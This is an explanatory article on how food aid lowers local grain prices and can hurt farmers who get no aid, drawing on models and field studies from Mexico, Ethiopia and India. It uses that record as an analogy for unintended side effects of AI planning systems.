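# Food aid's effects on local markets, and what they teach about AI systems that plan large interventions

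## What food aid is and why AI researchers might study it

Food aid is food that crosses a border as a gift, or on easier terms than a commercial sale. Governments, United Nations agencies and charities have moved it on a large scale since the 1950s, and over 90 per cent of it is cereals, according to Nunn and Qian (2016), in *The Determinants of Food-Aid Provisions to Africa and the Developing World*. It has kept many people alive, but economists have argued since 1960 that it can also unintentionally hurt farmers in the receiving country, who get no aid themselves, by lowering the price of their crops. AI researchers call this kind of harm a side effect, and they have spent about a decade looking for ways to stop AI systems from causing it. Food aid gives them a long, well-documented example of a large, well-intended plan whose side effects are disputed.

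### The forms food aid takes

Awokuse (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of Food Aid on Recipient Countries*, divides food aid into emergency, project and programme aid. Historically, the great bulk was programme aid, which one government gives, lends or sells cheaply to another. Emergency aid, in which relief workers hand out rations after a drought, a flood or a war, is more familiar. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, reported putting 90 per cent of its resources into emergencies in 2003, as Barrett (2006) notes in *Food Aid's Intended and Unintended Consequences*.

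Programme aid reached people through ordinary markets. *The Effects of United States Agricultural Surplus Disposal Programs on Recipient Countries* (Witt and Eicher, 1964) describes the steps for American shipments. The two governments signed an agreement on commodities and rough amounts. An American firm, usually a private one, exported the wheat, and the US government paid it in dollars. An importer in the receiving country paid for the wheat in local currency, which the receiving government collected and passed to the US embassy. The wheat then went through local mills and shops, where consumers paid the market price and could not tell it was aid. A hungry family with no money got nothing from such a shipment except, perhaps, a lower price.

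Selling donated food to raise money is known as monetisation, and charities do it too. Their food usually arrives as project aid, meaning food that supports a particular scheme. In food-for-work, for example, labourers build a road or dig a channel and take their wages in grain. Over the years charities began selling part of this food to cover their running costs, until project and programme aid became hard to tell apart. The practice continues. Under a programme called Food for Progress, the US Department of Agriculture sells American commodities, usually in the recipient countries' own markets, and spends the proceeds on agricultural development. It bought 460,000 tonnes for the purpose in the 2025 fiscal year, at a value of $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Food Assistance* (2026). (The larger Food for Peace programme, which gives food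 away, passed to the same department in 2026 after the government closed its aid agency.)

These differences matter to local farmers. A ration given to a family with no money for grain takes few customers away from them, but the same grain sold at the local market competes directly with their own.

All the forms of aid above are in-kind, meaning that the food itself comes in from outside. Barrett points out that a gift of food makes recipients richer, so they want more food, but it adds more to supply than to demand because people do not spend all of any gain on food. If traders cannot easily move grain in and out, the local price tends to fall. A gift of cash, by contrast, adds only to demand, so the price may rise. A higher price helps net sellers, households that sell more food than they buy, but hurts net buyers who do not receive the cash. Changing the form of aid therefore changes who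 is unintentionally harmed, and Barrett doubts that any food aid programme can have only the effects its designers wanted.

### A law for disposing of surpluses

The American programme grew out of a storage problem. To hold up farm prices, the US government bought crops through a public body, the Commodity Credit Corporation, and accumulated far more than it could sell. Its stocks were still at a record in February 1956, worth more than nine billion dollars, and Johnston (1957) notes in *Farm Surpluses and Foreign Policy* that storing them alone was expensive.

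The U.S. Congress addressed the country's crop surpluses with *Public Law 480*, which took effect in July 1954. Its first listed purpose was to "increase the consumption of United States agricultural commodities in foreign countries", and its statement of policy does not mention hunger. Title I let the president sell surplus crops to friendly nations for their own currencies, at a cost of up to $700 million. The United States could then spend those currencies on strategic materials, military equipment or developing new markets for American crops, among other things. Title II allowed gifts of up to $300 million for famine and other urgent relief. By 1961, shipments under the law made up 43 per cent of US public economic aid, according to Witt and Eicher's figures.

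Congress considered how food aid might affect some third parties. The 1954 law required the president to protect the usual sales of American crops and take care that Title I sales did not "unduly disrupt" world prices. Famine gifts were not to displace sales that somebody would otherwise have made. From 1958, Witt and Eicher report, the protection also covered the commercial exports of other friendly countries. No clause in the 1954 law mentions farmers in the countries receiving the food. The closest provision applied to food sent through charities and international organisations, for which officials had to obtain assurance that recipients would not cut their normal spending on food. Where that held, local sellers would have kept their customers, though there is no sign that Congress had those sellers in mind.

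The law's stated aims have changed since. In 1966 Congress removed the language about using surpluses efficiently and added the fight against hunger and malnutrition. In 2008 it gave the law its present name, the Food for Peace Act, and removed the aim of developing export markets for American crops, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *United States policy* section show.

### Schultz's warning

In a December 1960 article on what American surpluses were worth to poor countries, the economist Theodore Schultz raised the problem that food aid can discourage local farming. *A Note on the Income Effects of P.L. 480 Food Aid* (1990), a conference paper by a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, explains the problem clearly. Imports under Public Law 480 add to the food on sale in the recipient country at any given price, and buyers will take the extra only if the price drops.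 A lower price gives farmers less reason to grow food, so the aid may shrink the harvest of a country that was already short of food. Economists call this fall in local production the disincentive effect.

Schultz also suggested a rule for estimating how far the price would fall. If a one per cent rise in the price of grain makes people buy half a per cent less of it, the rule predicts that aid equal to one per cent of consumption will lower the price by two per cent. According to the same conference paper, another economist, Franklin Fisher, showed in 1963 that the rule holds only if farmers produce the same amount whatever the price. That assumption fits poorly with a theory that lower prices discourage farmers from producing. If farmers do cut back, less food reaches the market, so the aid causes both a smaller harvest and a lower price, though the price falls by less than Schultz's rule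 predicts.

A second concern, which Awokuse describes, was that a government with a steady supply of cheap foreign grain could put off unpopular reforms and move money away from agriculture. Farmers could lose out this way even in years when the market price did not fall.

Awokuse lists the price argument's assumptions: the recipient country's food market is closed to trade and free of government intervention, the aid is the same kind of food that local farmers grow, it goes to everyone and not only to the poorest, and it adds to the country's normal imports rather than replacing any of them. Awokuse considers the whole set unrealistic and concludes that the case for a disincentive effect may be weak. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the effect as automatic. But most of these conditions can be partly met, and a market that is nearly closed to trade, as a remote district's may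 be, should behave rather like Schultz's model.

The law itself could help bring about the last condition. American officials, following Congress, pressed recipient countries to keep up their commercial imports so that food aid would not take sales from exporters. To the extent that a country complied, the aid added to the supply in its market, as Schultz's argument requires. A rule meant to protect exporters could therefore shift more of the cost onto local farmers.

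### What AI researchers mean by a side effect

Much of the AI work on this subject comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward, and anything the designer leaves out does not count. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the system should treat the rest of the world while doing it. Designers tend to get the first part roughly right, since the task is why they built the system. The second part is much harder to write because it has to specify everything that ought to stay as it is.

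A side effect is a change that a plan causes outside its assigned goal and that the reward does not account for. It can be good, as when bread becomes cheaper for townspeople who were never on an aid list.

Lindner and colleagues count only the side effects that would remain if the system pursued its reward perfectly, and they treat mistakes as a separate problem. For example, a relief agency's goal might be tonnes delivered. If thieves empty a warehouse, the agency has failed at its own goal, so the loss doesn't count as a side effect. If every sack arrives and the price of maize then collapses at harvest time, the agency has fully met its goal, and better logistics would only have brought the collapse on sooner. The harm to Schultz's farmers therefore counts as a side effect.

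Food aid and AI planning can go wrong in the same way. A planner, human or machine, chooses the plan that scores best on something it can measure, such as tonnes delivered or people fed. The plan also affects something nobody is measuring, in this case the price of grain in nearby markets. The plan harms people the target doesn't count, farmers who receive nothing and whose losses appear in no delivery report. This can happen without malice or incompetence, and the planner can't detect it from its own figures.

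The planners are AI systems that choose or carry out plans affecting many people, such as where to send goods or money. A planner might be an optimisation program that allocates grain among districts, or a reinforcement-learning system that sets the size of cash payments. It might also be an agent built on a language model, which takes an instruction in ordinary words and then places orders, writes to suppliers and moves funds by itself. Such agents already carry out long tasks, including software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The instruction specifies the agent's goal, as the reward does in reinforcement learning, and it can leave out just as much of what matters.

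AI researchers can study side effects without looking at grain markets, and mostly they do, but their standard examples are small. Lindner and colleagues discuss a vase on a conveyor belt, and another vase that a draught knocks over because an agent left the front door open. These examples leave out people who change their plans in response to the agent, as farmers, traders and governments do in response to aid. Such reactions are slow and hard to trace, and Barrett treats them as the main source of unintended consequences in aid. Any AI system that plans on a large scale will encounter them, and food aid provides decades of evidence on what they look like, including a long debate over whether the feared effect existed at all.

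### Donors had reasons of their own

Researchers who study AI side effects usually assume that the designer would want to avoid the harm but failed to specify this. The comparison with food aid is limited because donors also had interests of their own. Witt and Eicher list foreign policy and trade alongside humanitarian concern among the American motives, and the 1954 law openly states the first two but not the third. Shipping companies also had a stake, since at least half of American food aid must travel on US-flag vessels (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

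Aid shipments reflect these interests. Nunn and Qian examined cereal aid between pairs of countries from 1971 to 2008. They found that American food aid rose in the two years after a good American harvest, a pattern they found for no other donor. American aid also responded rather weakly to need. When a recipient's cereal harvest was 10 per cent smaller, American aid was about 1.2 per cent larger, while Belgian aid was about 2.8 per cent larger.

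This makes it hard to explain the record by a lack of foresight alone. In 1965, five years after Schultz's article, food aid reached its peak and made up 22 per cent of all aid to developing countries. Donors may not have absorbed the warning, or they may have doubted it, judged that the good outweighed the harm, or cared more about their own farmers. An AI developer that profits from a harmful side effect of its product could be in a similar position. A better forecast would not solve that problem, because it comes from the developer's incentives.

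A tonne of wheat has the same effect on a local price whether the donor shipped it out of pity or to clear a warehouse, but the donor's motive may affect how quickly they correct any harm. The food aid record is therefore a better guide to how a large plan harms bystanders, and how to detect that harm, than to how quickly a well-meaning planner would correct it.

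## How a food shipment changes local prices and harvests

A shipment of grain lowers the local price only if it takes customers away from local grain sellers, which it nearly always does to some extent. How far the price falls depends on what recipients do with the food, how farmers and buyers respond, and whether traders can move grain in and out of the area.

### From the delivery to the next planting

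Suppose a family that normally buys 60 kilograms of maize a month now receives 50 kilograms free. This frees most of its maize budget, which it spends partly on more food and partly on soap, school fees or an old debt. If the family eats 20 kilograms more maize than before, it eats 80 kilograms in total and buys only 30 of them, so local sellers lose half of their maize sales to that family.

Local food sellers lose no sales only if the families who receive food aid eat all of it on top of their usual meals. Families rarely do, because demand for food rises more slowly than income (Engel's law), even when the income arrives as food.

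Recipients can also sell part of the ration, and the buyers then need less food from farmers and shops. Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, studied the monthly boxes of groceries that the Mexican government gave to poor villagers. Each box was worth about 206 pesos. They estimated that recipients used 116 pesos' worth in place of food they would have eaten anyway and presumably sold 55 pesos' worth. Only the remaining 35 pesos' worth, about a sixth of the box, added to what they ate.

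Sellers with fewer customers lower their prices. Farmers then get less for their harvest, and if they expect the low price to last, they plant less the next season or spend less on fertiliser. This cutback by farmers is the least certain step. Barrett cites research in Kenya suggesting that farmers choose their crops by long-term price trends and pay little attention to brief dips. A single emergency delivery should therefore discourage them less than deliveries every year.

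### The price fall in a closed market

Fisher (1963), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Impact of Food Surplus Disposal*, gave this chain its standard mathematical form. The model starts from the condition that local farmers' supply plus the aid must equal demand, which Williams and Schuh (1980) set out in *Food Aid and Induced Technical Change*. A small extension accounts for the extra food people eat because of the aid itself.

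Imagine a district that grows all its own grain and trades with nobody. Aid arrives equal to a share a of what the district consumes. At the old price, recipients eat a fraction α of the aid as an extra, so the remaining (1 − α)a has no buyer. The price has to fall until that surplus is gone. As it falls, farmers grow less and people buy more. Economists measure each response by an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price. Call the sizes of the supply and demand elasticities e_s and e_d. If the price falls by a fraction x, farmers cut output by e_s × x and buyers take e_d × x more, so the surplus disappears when

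(1 − α)a = (e_s + e_d)x

and the fall in price is

x = (1 − α)a / (e_s + e_d).

This approximation works for modest changes. Suppose the district consumes 1,000 tonnes and receives 100, so a is 0.10. Let α be 0.4, e_s 0.3 and e_d 0.5. Recipients eat 40 tonnes of the aid on top of their usual food, which leaves 60 tonnes without a buyer. The price falls by 0.06 / 0.8, or 7.5 per cent. Farmers then grow 2.25 per cent less, or 22.5 tonnes, and people buy another 37.5 tonnes because food is cheaper, which together account for the 60 tonnes.

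The district now eats 77.5 tonnes more than before, so the aid has done most of what its donors wanted. Farmers' revenue has fallen by nearly 10 per cent because they sell less grain at a lower price. The same delivery caused both changes, but a count of people fed would not show the farmers' loss.

The elasticities in this example are illustrative, but some evidence supports the value of α. *In-Kind Transfers and Household Food Consumption* (del Ninno and Dorosh) used a 1998/99 survey of rural Bangladesh to estimate how much donated wheat people ate on top of what they would have eaten anyway. Programmes that gave small rations transferred 717,000 tons of wheat and raised demand for it by 287,000 tons, or 40 per cent of the amount transferred.

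In the same survey, people ate about 30 per cent of a small ration on top of what they would otherwise have eaten, but almost none of a large one, and extra cash hardly raised their wheat consumption. Standard theory predicts the reverse. A small ration should work like cash, since the family buys that much less, while a large ration should raise consumption more if the surplus is hard to sell. One possible reason for the result is that women received many of the small rations and may have had more say over how the household used them, but Del Ninno and Dorosh leave the question open. An agency has to measure α, because theory alone may be wrong even about which size of ration raises consumption more.

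An agency can influence α by choosing who receives the aid. Abdulai, Barrett and Hazell (2004) point out in *Food Aid for Market Development in Sub-Saharan Africa* that poor people spend more of any extra income on food, so aid that reaches only them disturbs the market least. Monetisation, the sale of donated food, is at the other extreme. Buyers pay the market price and receive no gift, so α is close to zero, and in the example the price would fall by 12.5 per cent instead of 7.5.

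Schultz's rule that prices fall two per cent for each one per cent of aid is the formula with both α and e_s set to zero. Under that rule, the price would fall by 20 per cent. Fisher showed that aid leaves farm output undiminished only in two unlikely cases, when buyers would take any amount at the going price or when farmers would grow the same amount at any price. At worst, farm output falls by as much as the aid adds.

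Fisher's version also covers countries that already get some of their food from abroad. With the same elasticities and α at zero, aid equal to one per cent of the harvest lowers the price by 1.25 per cent where farmers grow everything the country eats. Where they grow only half of it, the price falls by about 0.8 per cent, because there are more buyers per tonne of local harvest to absorb the surplus. Aid equal to a given share of the harvest therefore lowers prices more in a country that nearly feeds itself than in one that has long depended on foreign grain.

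The explanation above treats food as one good with one price, but real shipments contain specific foods, which affect demand for other foods differently. Donated wheat takes customers from maize and rice, while donated cooking oil may raise demand for meat and vegetables. The same delivery may therefore hurt maize farmers and help vegetable growers nearby.

The formula also assumes that the market sets the price. According to Bezuneh and Deaton (1981), in *Food Aid Disincentives and Economic Development*, Fisher doubted this assumption because most governments receiving food aid controlled prices in some way. Tunisia's government fixed grain prices and paid any difference from the import price, so a surplus there could strain the government's budget without changing the price farmers received. Williams and Schuh describe governments that required farmers to sell them a quota of grain at a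 low price and let them sell the rest on the open market. Food aid could reduce the quota, leaving farmers with more grain to sell at the higher price, so their average price might rise.

### When traders can move grain

If the same district can instead buy from outside at a fixed price, the 60 tonnes without a buyer no longer push the price down, because merchants import 60 tonnes less, or 6 per cent of consumption. The price and the harvest stay the same, and the loss falls on whoever used to supply those imports.

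This works only if the district has enough imports to cut. Suppose maize costs $200 a tonne in the nearest city and transport to the district by lorry costs $50 a tonne. Merchants will bring maize in when the local price reaches $250, known as import parity, and carry it out when the price drops below $150. Between those two prices, neither trip is profitable, so local supply and demand set the price. If the district had been importing only 4 per cent of its food, the aid would replace all of those imports, and the remaining aid, equal to 2 per cent of the district's food, would lower the price by about 2.5 per cent. Del Ninno and Dorosh attach the same condition to their estimates for Bangladesh, where the wheat programmes could affect the price when it was below import parity.

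A bad road widens the range of prices at which a district doesn't trade with other markets. If the lorry costs $100 a tonne, that range runs from $100 to $300, so a glut can push the local price much lower before traders can profit from hauling grain away. Atkin and Donaldson found in 2015 that distance raises trade costs four to five times as much in Ethiopia and Nigeria as in the United States, as *In Kind Transfers as Insurance* (2022) notes.

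Isolation also changes what counts as a large shipment. A thousand tonnes is 0.1 per cent of consumption in a country that eats a million tonnes, but 10 per cent in a cut-off district that eats ten thousand. A delivery can therefore look harmless in national figures when most of it is going to one such district. Economists use the term "market integration" for how strongly local prices are linked to prices elsewhere, and Barrett lists weak integration among the conditions that make harm to farmers most likely.

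Real countries seem to lie between the closed and open cases. Barrett cites an estimate that each kilogram of food aid displaces 0.3 kilograms of commercial imports. In a fully open market, the figure would be 0.6 if people ate 40 per cent of the aid on top of their usual food. Either people ate more than 40 per cent of the aid as extra food, or local sellers lost some sales too. Full compliance with the American rule that recipients keep up their usual imports would have prevented this fall in imports. Williams and Schuh thought compliance was tenuous at best, which probably helped local farmers.

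### A village with one shop

Good roads are not quite enough to hold the price steady. Cunha and colleagues explain why with a Cournot model, in which each of a few sellers decides how much to sell given what the others are selling. Let demand be p = d − Q, where p is the price, Q the total quantity and d a number that rises when people want more. If N shops each pay c for a unit of stock, the price comes out at

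p = (d + Nc) / (N + 1).

Free food lowers d, since villagers need less from the shops. Suppose stock costs 10 pesos, d starts at 40 and the gift lowers it by 3. A single shop cuts its price from 25 pesos to 23.50, a fall of 6 per cent. With five shops, the price falls from 15 pesos to 14.50, or 3.3 per cent. With very many shops, the price is already close to 10 pesos and hardly moves.

The price falls because a shop with few rivals charges well above its costs and has room to cut. Under the reasoning for an open market, the price would not have changed, since shops can buy all the stock they want at 10 pesos throughout. Villagers gain what the shopkeeper loses, and the market may work better because the old price was too high. In the Mexican villages, the aid affected prices only where shops had the power to charge well above their costs, or where local prices followed Mexico City's loosely.

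The effect on price depends on how demand changes. If the gift reduced every villager's purchases by the same proportion at each price, the standard model would predict no change in price. A shop that loses enough business may also stop stocking rice or close, leaving fewer sellers, and the price could then climb back to its old level or higher.

### Arriving at harvest

Many farming areas have a lean season, the months before the harvest when last year's grain has run out. Poor families then have little money for food, so a ration replaces few purchases and α is high. At harvest, granaries are full and families would otherwise eat their own crop or buy a neighbour's, so more of the aid displaces local grain.

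Farmers cannot reduce a crop they have already grown. With e_s at zero, the price in the worked example falls by 12 per cent instead of 7.5, and by 16 per cent if α also drops to 0.2. Aid often arrives at harvest by accident, when an agency orders grain for the lean season but the ship is late. Barrett thinks late arrival at least partly caused several of the price falls that researchers have recorded in Africa.

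If farmers expect the aid to return, they plant less, and the smaller harvest raises the price from 12 per cent below its old level to 7.5 per cent below. If the aid then doesn't come, the district is 2.25 per cent short of grain and the price rises to about 4.5 per cent above its old level, so an unreliable programme can hurt sellers one year and buyers the next.

Timing also affects labour. A food-for-work scheme that hires people during planting season may leave too few workers for their own fields and shrink the harvest, even if grain prices don't change.

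### Who gains and who loses

Barrett sorts people in the receiving area by whether they get the aid and whether they are net buyers or net sellers of food. Food brought in from outside affects their welfare as follows.

| | Net buyers | Net sellers |
|---|---|---|
| **Receive aid** | Very positive | Ambiguous |
| **Do not receive aid** | Positive | Negative |

Net buyers pay less for the food they buy whether or not they are on the list, and those on the list also get the ration. Farmers who have a surplus and get no ration lose money. In the worked example, a farmer who sells a tonne loses the value of 75 kilograms. Net sellers who receive aid gain the ration but earn less from what they sell. With a ration of 50 kilograms and a price fall of 7.5 per cent, a family breaks even if it sells a little over 600 kilograms, and one that sells more would have been better off without the programme.

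The smallest farmers are commonly net buyers, as Abdulai and colleagues note. They buy more of their staple crop than they sell, so cheaper grain helps them. Barrett adds that net buyers make up most of the poorest people in virtually every community. The fall in price, taken alone, is therefore good for most of the people a relief agency most wants to help. This is some defence of food aid, but farmers who are net sellers lose income when the price falls, and nobody compensates those who receive no aid.

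The table covers only cases where the price falls. If imports fall instead, people without aid neither gain nor lose, and the cost shifts to foreign exporters and the merchants who handle their grain. The table also leaves out grain traders, and Barrett found little or no research on how food aid affects them.

### How aid can help farmers grow more

Food aid can also raise output. In the planting and growing months, many small farmers run out of cash just when they need seed, fertiliser and hired hands, and few can borrow at a rate they can afford. A ration during those months frees money for the farm that they would have spent on food. Abdulai and colleagues add that a family with food in the house may avoid selling a goat or an ox that it would later have to replace.

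A second version of the argument works through the whole economy. Mohapatra, Barrett and colleagues (1999), in *Does Food Aid Really Discourage Food Production?*, modelled a typical farm household that grows food with its own labour and bought inputs, in a country where many markets work badly or not at all. They split the effect of aid, A, on food output, Q, into three parts:

dQ/dA = (∂Q/∂P_f)(dP_f/dA) + (∂Q/∂w)(dw/dA) + (∂Q/∂P_x)(dP_x/dA)

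Here P_f is the price of food, w is the value to the family of an hour of its labour, and P_x is the price of inputs such as fertiliser. The food-price term, Schultz's effect, is negative or zero. The input term is positive or zero. If aid replaces commercial imports, the country spends less foreign currency on food, so its own currency may strengthen and make imported fertiliser cheaper. The labour term can be positive or negative. A better-off family may want more rest, which raises w, while cheaper food makes an hour in the field worth less, which lowers w. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that theory cannot determine whether aid raises or lowers output.

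The argument that food aid helps farmers by strengthening the national currency looks weak. It assumes that the aid replaces imports. In a remote district that imports no food, farmers take the full fall in price, and a stronger currency does little for those who buy no fertiliser. Barrett, who helped develop the model, wrote in 2006 that food aid was probably too small to move exchange rates much. The argument that aid helps cash-poor farmers at planting time is more convincing, provided that they are on the aid list and the food comes on time.

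Williams and Schuh suggest that falling profits may push farmers to look for better methods and to press research stations for them, which could eventually raise output above its old level. This requires research stations with better methods to offer and a way to get them to farmers. Otherwise, Williams and Schuh expect low prices to drive land and labour out of farming. Even when output does rise, farmers who never adopt the new methods end up with lower incomes or sell their farms.

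Extra output from aid recipients can hurt farmers outside the programme, because it lowers the price they all receive. Suppose aid to the closed district lets recipients buy enough seed and fertiliser to raise the district's potential harvest by 3.6 per cent at any given price. That increase just cancels the disincentive effect, so total output is the same as before the aid. But the price is now 12 per cent below its old level instead of 7.5 per cent. Harvest statistics would show no harm, yet farmers who got neither food nor fertiliser would be worse off than if the recipients had been unable to afford the extra seed and fertiliser.

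## What happened to prices where food was delivered

Economists who measured prices after deliveries of free food have mostly found falls of a few per cent or no detectable fall. Other reports describe much steeper falls, chiefly in Africa, but the evidence that aid caused them is weaker. The two sets of findings come largely from different kinds of aid and market, so both could be right.

### The Mexican villages

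The best evidence comes from Cunha and colleagues' study of Mexican grocery boxes, because the villages that received them were chosen at random. When the scheme began in late 2003, the government picked 208 poor villages in eight southern states. In half of them, poor households received a box of food each month. In a quarter they received 150 pesos a month in cash, and in the rest they received nothing. Random assignment removes most of the difficulty of separating the effect of aid from the effect of whatever prompted it. Outside an experiment, aid tends to go where the harvest has failed or food is expensive.

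The scheme was large for the villages. About 89 per cent of households qualified, and the boxes brought in food worth 16 per cent of what a village normally spent on food. The monthly delivery of corn flour roughly equalled all the corn flour the village would otherwise have eaten. The cash was worth less than the shop price of a box, but recipients would not have bought everything in the box themselves, and Cunha and colleagues estimate that they valued a box at only about 146 pesos. Food and cash therefore made families better off by similar amounts, so any difference in prices between the two groups of villages should come mainly from the extra food.

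Surveyors visited up to three shops per village in late 2005. Cunha and colleagues dropped 14 villages from the analysis, most often because price data were missing. In the remaining villages, they found that the foods in the box cost 3.7 per cent less where boxes were delivered than where nothing was, and 3.9 per cent less than where cash was given. Prices were 0.2 per cent higher in the cash villages than in those that received nothing, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

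The comparison of food with cash, which matters to a donor choosing between them, is firmer than the comparison of food with no aid. If food and cash had the same effect on prices, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty. The comparison with no aid has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly 8 per cent to no fall at all. Schultz's warning was about aid compared with no aid, so even the best experiment available gives it only moderate support.

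The lower prices lasted. Villages had joined the scheme over 14 months, so by the time of the survey some had received boxes for 8 months and others for 22. Prices had not recovered in the villages that had received boxes longest, and if anything they were slightly lower there. The government did not choose the starting dates at random, which weakens this comparison a little. Two years is long enough for shopkeepers to change what they order, but it may be too short for shops to close or new ones to open.

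A fall of 3.7 per cent is small for so much food. With the elasticities from the earlier worked example, prices in a closed market would have had to fall by about 17 per cent to absorb it. These villages were evidently not closed markets, since shops could order less from their distributors. The aid had no clear effect on the prices of 51 foods that were not in the box. They were about 1 per cent higher in the box villages than in the villages without aid, a difference well within the margin of error.

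### Which villages saw the larger falls

Cunha and colleagues split the villages in half using an index of income, population and remoteness. In the less developed half, the foods in the box cost about 5 per cent less than in the cash villages, compared with less than 3 per cent in the other half. They conclude that price effects are much larger in poor, remote places.

Compared with villages that received nothing, prices in villages that received food fell by almost the same amount in the less developed half (3.6 per cent) as in the more developed half (3.3 per cent). The gap between food and cash villages is wider in the less developed half largely because cash raised prices there by 1.5 per cent, while prices in the more developed cash villages fell by 0.7 per cent. The difference between the two halves in the size of this gap could easily be due to chance. Cunha and colleagues estimate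 that lower prices in the less developed villages were worth an extra 28 pesos a month to a family that buys its food, or 14 per cent of the value of the aid, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Direct measures of how the market worked predicted the price falls better. In villages where prices moved largely independently of Mexico City's, the foods in the box were 6.3 per cent cheaper than under cash, compared with 0.6 per cent in villages where prices followed Mexico City's more closely. The foods were also 5.5 per cent cheaper than under cash where shops seemed able to charge well above their costs, and no cheaper elsewhere. These differences are only borderline statistically significant, but they suggest that poverty and remoteness matter mostly because outside goods and rival sellers are less likely to reach poor, remote villages.

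The experiment is weaker evidence about farmers than about shops, because villagers produced none of the packaged foods in the box except beans, which about a tenth of households grew for themselves. When the price of rice falls, a shopkeeper can order less the next month, but a farmer with a field of ripe maize has fewer choices. Evidence about farmers has to come from places where the aid was the same kind of grain that people nearby were growing.

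### Ethiopia's safety net

Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme supports more than seven million poor rural people, mostly in return for public works such as building roads and controlling erosion. It pays in cash or grain, and the grain rate is three kilograms of cereal for a day's work. Nearly all the grain comes from abroad. Most payments fall between January and July, outside the main farming season.

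Hoddinott, Stifel and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of large-scale social protection interventions on grain prices*, matched these payments with monthly grain prices in 233 localities during 2015. Because the aid wasn't randomly assigned, they compared localities within the same district and adjusted for the month, the type of grain and market features such as size and roads. Officials had fixed the mix of food and cash before the year began, so prices are unlikely to have determined the aid.

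The study found that neither cash nor food aid as a whole had a detectable effect on prices. Maize aid by itself did lower grain prices, by 1.3 per cent for an extra kilogram a month for every household in a locality. But the average delivery of maize was only a tenth of a kilogram per household, so the average effect was about 0.1 per cent. Wheat, which made up nearly all of the food aid, did not lower the price of wheat but lowered the price of maize by about 1 per cent. That is odd, and with so many combinations of grains to test, one or two apparent effects may be due to chance.

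In markets more than 40 kilometres from a city of at least 20,000 people, the average delivery of food lowered grain prices by 1.2 per cent, but it had no effect in nearer markets. This difference disappeared when Hoddinott and colleagues set the cutoff at 25 kilometres instead. They describe all the effects they found as "trivially small" and suggest that worries about harm to local grain markets may not be warranted.

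A weakness of the study is that it relied on local leaders and other well-informed residents to recall, in early 2016, prices from the whole of the previous year. However, their answers closely followed the trends in official statistics. The small effects are more reassuring because the programme encouraged districts to ask for cash rather than food where markets had food to sell. Food should therefore have gone disproportionately to places with poor markets, where in theory it would cause the most trouble.

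The effects are small partly because the average delivery was small. Spread over every household and every month of the year, food aid came to less than three kilograms per household a month. In the remoter markets, each kilogram per household lowered prices by about 0.4 per cent. If 40 per cent of the families in a remote locality each received 50 kilograms in one month, the average would be 20 kilograms per household, and at the same rate the price would fall by about 8 per cent. This calculation goes beyond what Hoddinott and colleagues report, and it assumes that the effect is proportional to the amount delivered. But such deliveries were possible, since the rules let a family of five earn up to 75 kilograms a month. The average delivery's effect can fairly be called "trivially small", but a large delivery to a remote market could have lowered prices a good deal more.

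### Earlier Ethiopian studies disagree

Two studies of earlier years reached different conclusions. Tadesse and Shively (2009) found that food aid lowered prices in three Ethiopian markets between 1996 and 2006 once shipments passed a certain size. Arega and Shively, in *Food aid, cash transfers and producer prices in Ethiopia*, found that food aid had no strong effect on the prices farmers received in 37 zones between 2007 and 2010.

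In the later study, a raw comparison linked emergency aid in one month to lower prices the next month for wheat, maize and teff, an Ethiopian staple grain. Arega and Shively then adjusted for rainfall, harvests, the season and the general trend in prices. The link with wheat prices shrank by almost three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant, the link with maize prices vanished, and only a weak link with teff prices remained. They also lost a fifth of their observations at this step, which may account for some of the change. Much of what had looked like an effect of aid probably came from the weather, the season and a general decline in prices.

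Bias can also work in the opposite direction. If a drought in a neighbouring region raises prices and brings in aid at the same time, the aid will seem harmless even if prices would have been higher without it. Arega and Shively acknowledge that they could not address this directly, though they expect it to be minor. Their zones were also large, averaging about 840,000 people, so a steep price fall in one small market could have little effect on its zone's average.

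Arega and Shively attribute the disagreement to a change in policy. Until about 2005, Ethiopia relied on emergency appeals, and aid arrived in large, irregular amounts. *Does Food Aid Disrupt Local Food Market?* (Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann, 2014) reports that wheat aid equalled about 40 per cent of the country's wheat production from 1994 and as much as 100 per cent in 2000 and 2003. The safety net replaced much of this with planned payments to chosen families. That change could plausibly have weakened the effect on prices, but the two studies also used different data. Tadesse and Shively had only yearly shipment figures and had to estimate how much aid arrived each month.

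Another well-known estimate for Ethiopia is based on elasticities from earlier research rather than recorded price changes. Levinsohn and McMillan (2007) used these elasticities to calculate how much aid should lower the price, much as the formula in the previous section does. Kirwan and McMillan (2007) found no apparent relationship between food aid and the prices farmers received, and objected that the calculation relied on unrealistic assumptions. A planner can use a closed-market formula to identify risks, but it is a poor substitute for recording prices in the market.

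Ferrière and Suwa-Eisenmann studied households rather than prices, following families in Ethiopian villages from 1994 to 2009 to see whether those who received aid grew, bought or sold wheat. After the policy change, which they date to 2004, families who received food aid were more likely to sell wheat, and in 2004 they were also less likely to buy it. Both changes would tend to push the local price down. In the survey that Hoddinott and colleagues used, 93 per cent of households receiving food said that they never sold any of it. Both findings can be true if families ate the donated wheat and sold more of their own. In that case, a relief agency that checked only whether its food was being sold in the market would miss most of the effect.

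### A smaller ration in India

India's Public Distribution System supplies families with cheap grain. A 2024 study by Gadenne and co-authors estimated the effect of one of its rations on local prices. *The Form of Transfers*, a set of lecture slides by Gadenne and Singhal (2025), reports the result as a fall of 0.6 per cent that was not statistically significant.

The study of the Indian ration compares it with the food boxes in Mexico, which were much larger. If the effect is proportional to the size of the transfer, the Mexican result implies that the Indian ration should lower prices by about 1.6 per cent. The Indian estimate is consistent with both that figure and no effect, so it does not contradict the Mexican experiment but adds little support for a price fall. A study needs very precise data to distinguish the effect of such a small transfer from no effect.

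Gadenne and Singhal conclude from a wider set of studies, including a large cash experiment in Kenya, that transfers usually have no detectable effect on local prices but can affect them in remote rural areas. They also cite research finding that government-supplied milk in Mexico lowered the price of milk in private shops, possibly because those shops had faced little competition.

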